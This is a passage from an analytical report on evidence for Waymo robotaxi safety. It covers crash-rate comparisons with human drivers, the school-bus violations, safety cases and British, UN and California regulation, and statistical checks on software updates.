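The human figure is an average over all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Beating that average benefits the public, since Waymo's cars share the streets with these drivers, but it doesn't show that the cars are better than an attentive driver.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026) adds that Waymo should compare its cars with newer human-driven ones, which have better driver assistance. If alert people in new cars had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer than those people, compared with 82% fewer than the average driver.

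Time and place also affect the comparison. Driving downtown at 2 a.m. on a weekend is riskier than commuting on a Tuesday morning. Waymo published two studies in July 2026 on how to adjust for this. Waymo says its human benchmarks are for surface streets, so they are little help in judging its cars on freeways.

#### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, separately compared driverless and human crash rates using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Self-driving companies have to report even minor bumps that human drivers rarely mention to the police, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, this left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of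 human drivers in the same places.

With 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%, allowing only for chance. The result also depends on the researchers' judgement of what people would report, but it would take a great many misjudged crashes to erase a gap this size.

Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) breaks down the IIHS results by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, and for San Francisco it reports 90% fewer. The two San Francisco figures are compatible because the analyses cover different years and the IIHS one includes crashes without injuries, but the gap between them shows how much the percentage depends on what researchers count.

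Lower speed limits probably explain part of the difference in severity. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened on streets with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo's cars also had a higher share of their crashes in the dark than human drivers did, which is surprising for cars with lidar and radar. A taxi fleet may drive more at night, though, so the share of crashes in the dark doesn't show whether its risk per mile was higher then.

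Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets than the average driver does. The two analyses use some of the same crash reports, but researchers with no stake in Waymo reached a similar conclusion. The evidence is much weaker for deaths, for freeways and for comparisons with careful drivers in new cars.

### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

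An average over all driving barely changes in response to rare events. Suppose Waymo's cars had met a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, or 27,000 times in 270 million miles, and had illegally passed 1% of them, making 270 violations. If one violation in a hundred injured a child, there would be about three extra injuries, and the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82.1% to 81.9%. Parents would be right to find the violations unacceptable despite such a small change in the crash rate.

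Crash rates also omit dangerous driving that hurts nobody. According to Scripps News, a CNN analysis in June 2026 found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights or driving into oncoming traffic. Waymo said the incidents were largely isolated and that the overwhelming majority of rides are uneventful. Its low injury rate supports the claim about rides. The incidents are harder to accept as isolated where they share a cause, because cars that run the same software can repeat a mistake until someone changes the software, as happened at closed freeway lanes.

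But similar failures don't always share a cause. On 12 January 2026, after Waymo's school-bus recall, one of its cars was among six vehicles that passed a stopped school bus in Austin. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that, according to the NTSB, the car first stopped and asked a remote agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove on.

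The car's software had stopped the car and sent the agent a reasonable query, so retraining the driving policy might not have prevented this violation. A better fix might have been clearer video for the agent, or a rule that keeps the car stopped whenever its own sensors detect the stop arm. The case also suggests that not every violation in a list is evidence about the learned policy.

### What a company has to show before release

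Before a developer lets a new version drive, it needs to bring these kinds of evidence together, usually in a safety case. This is a written argument that the car is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard first published in 2020, describes what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. The developer has to justify its own maximum crash rate and choice of road tests, since the standard sets neither. It also has to keep checking after release that its claims still hold.

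One claim might be that the car can stop for a child who steps out near a school. The evidence could be simulated and track tests with a hidden child at various distances. The claim would also depend on assumptions, such as the map marking every place where children are likely to cross. A crash 40 feet beyond a slow zone would cast doubt on that assumption, even if the car had passed every test inside the zone. Writing the assumption down makes it easier for a reviewer to object to it before a crash happens.

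A safety case can be persuasive even if the car is unsafe. The developer chooses the claims and has a commercial interest in the car being judged safe, so the reliability of a safety case depends heavily on whether an independent reviewer can reject it.

#### Waymo's two tests

Scanlon and colleagues distinguish two standards for judging an automated car. A positive risk balance means the fleet as a whole does less harm than human drivers. Absence of unreasonable risk applies to particular events or hazards, and comparing the car with a reference driver is one way to test it.

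A release can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a new version prevents 20 injury crashes a year at junctions but causes two a year at school crossings that any attentive driver would have avoided. It improves the risk balance by 18 crashes a year, but the risk at the crossings is hard to call reasonable when the developer could fix it before release. A developer that considered only the risk balance would ship this version. It would be better to require both standards and to delay the release if the fix takes weeks. If the fix took years, the delay would cause more injuries than the fault, and the decision would be much harder.

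Waymo uses both kinds of evidence. It publishes fleet-wide crash rates and uses ReD to assess how well its cars avoid crashes, and it said in Senate testimony in February 2026 that such methods guide deployment. Scanlon and colleagues deliberately didn't set a pass mark. A pass mark could require the car to beat the reference driver in every scene, in each type of scene or only on average, and these standards differ greatly. A low-speed scrape that NIEON would have avoided shouldn't necessarily block a release that prevents deaths.

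#### Careful and competent

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles. These must aim for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads in Great Britain to be safer with the cars than without them. The second aim resembles a positive risk balance. The first is stricter than requiring the cars to be safer than the average driver, because that average includes drunk drivers.

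Competence and carefulness also apply to different parts of the car's driving in the Santa Monica crash. NIEON models a competent driver's quick, hard braking, and Waymo's figures suggest that its car did better than the model. Carefulness would include the choice to drive at 17 mph, which NIEON doesn't test. A regulator applying the British standard to such a crash would therefore need a second model, or human judges, to decide how fast a careful driver would have passed the queue.

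The United Nations writes vehicle rules that many countries adopt. Its regulation on automated lane keeping, which covers motorway-style driving, also relies on a model of a competent driver. Scanlon and colleagues criticise rules of this type for assuming a fixed response time, since real drivers respond faster to some dangers than to others. If the assumed time is too long for an obvious danger, a crash will count as unavoidable even though an attentive person would have avoided it. A broader set of UN rules for automated driving, which an expert working party agreed in draft in January 2026, relies less on a single model. Manufacturers would have to provide a safety case, have an audited safety management system, and report on how the cars perform in service.

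#### California's powers after release

California's regulation depends heavily on how the cars behave once they are on the road. Since July 2026, police there have been able to send a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before then, they could not issue a ticket because there was no driver to receive it. The state's 2026 regulations also let its Department of Motor Vehicles restrict part of a company's service without suspending the whole permit.

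The freeway ban of November 2026 is an example of a partial restriction. The department called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" on freeways, according to Scripps News, but let them keep running on city streets, where their record is good. A regulator that could only suspend the whole service would have had to choose between tolerating the freeway failures and withdrawing a service that probably prevents injuries. However, the department acted only after the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers in them.

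### What still counts after retraining

All these standards apply to a particular version of the car, but the developer keeps changing the car. Some evidence about an old version is still useful for the next one.

| Evidence about the old version | Use for the new version |
|---|---|
| Recorded scenes and reconstructed crashes | The new version can drive all of them |
| The old version's results in those scenes | A baseline that shows where behaviour has changed |
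| Checks on a runtime guard | Still valid if the guard, its inputs and its assumptions are unchanged |
| The simulator's realism score | Needs repeating where the new version drives differently |
| Miles driven on real roads | A reasonable first guess at the new crash rate, but not a measurement of it |

Re-running old scenes takes little effort and catches faults that have returned. It gives weaker evidence that a fix works, because engineers may have trained the policy on the same scenes they use to test it. They should hold back some variants from training, with different buses, streets and lighting. If the policy completes 300 randomly chosen variants without a violation, the same rule of three divided by the number of trials puts its failure rate in similar scenes below about 1%. Simulating a bus doesn't measure how often a remote agent will give the wrong answer, so engineers have to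 test the agents as well.

Real driving soon provides some evidence too. Waymo's cars had driven over 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Quartz (2026), and over 270 million by the end of June, an increase of nearly 4 million a week. At about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, the whole fleet should have about nine in three and a half weeks, or about 18 if a new version doubled the rate. An alarm set at 15 crashes would catch the doubling about four times in five and go off by mistake about 4% of the time.

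The same test would take about four years for crashes with serious injuries, because the fleet has had only about three such crashes in 270 million miles. Waymo will have replaced the software many times by then. The company can find out fairly quickly whether an update has made ordinary injuries more common, but it has to rely on simulation, track tests and near misses to judge the update's effect on the worst crashes.

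Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the harm a bad update can do, but evidence also accumulates more slowly. With a tenth of the fleet, the test for ordinary injuries would take about eight months. A small first release is therefore better for catching frequent faults, such as hesitation at junctions, than for measuring crash rates.

For a known fault, developers can count the faulty behaviour instead of waiting for injuries. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that in December 2025 Waymo said it believed its school-bus fixes were sufficient and that it wouldn't suspend service in school districts. Violations continued after the fix. Before the update, Waymo could have set a limit, such as no more than one violation in the next 1,000 encounters with a stopped bus, and agreed to keep its cars away from school buses if they exceeded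 it. It could have counted the violations with its cars' own cameras instead of waiting for a school district to do it.
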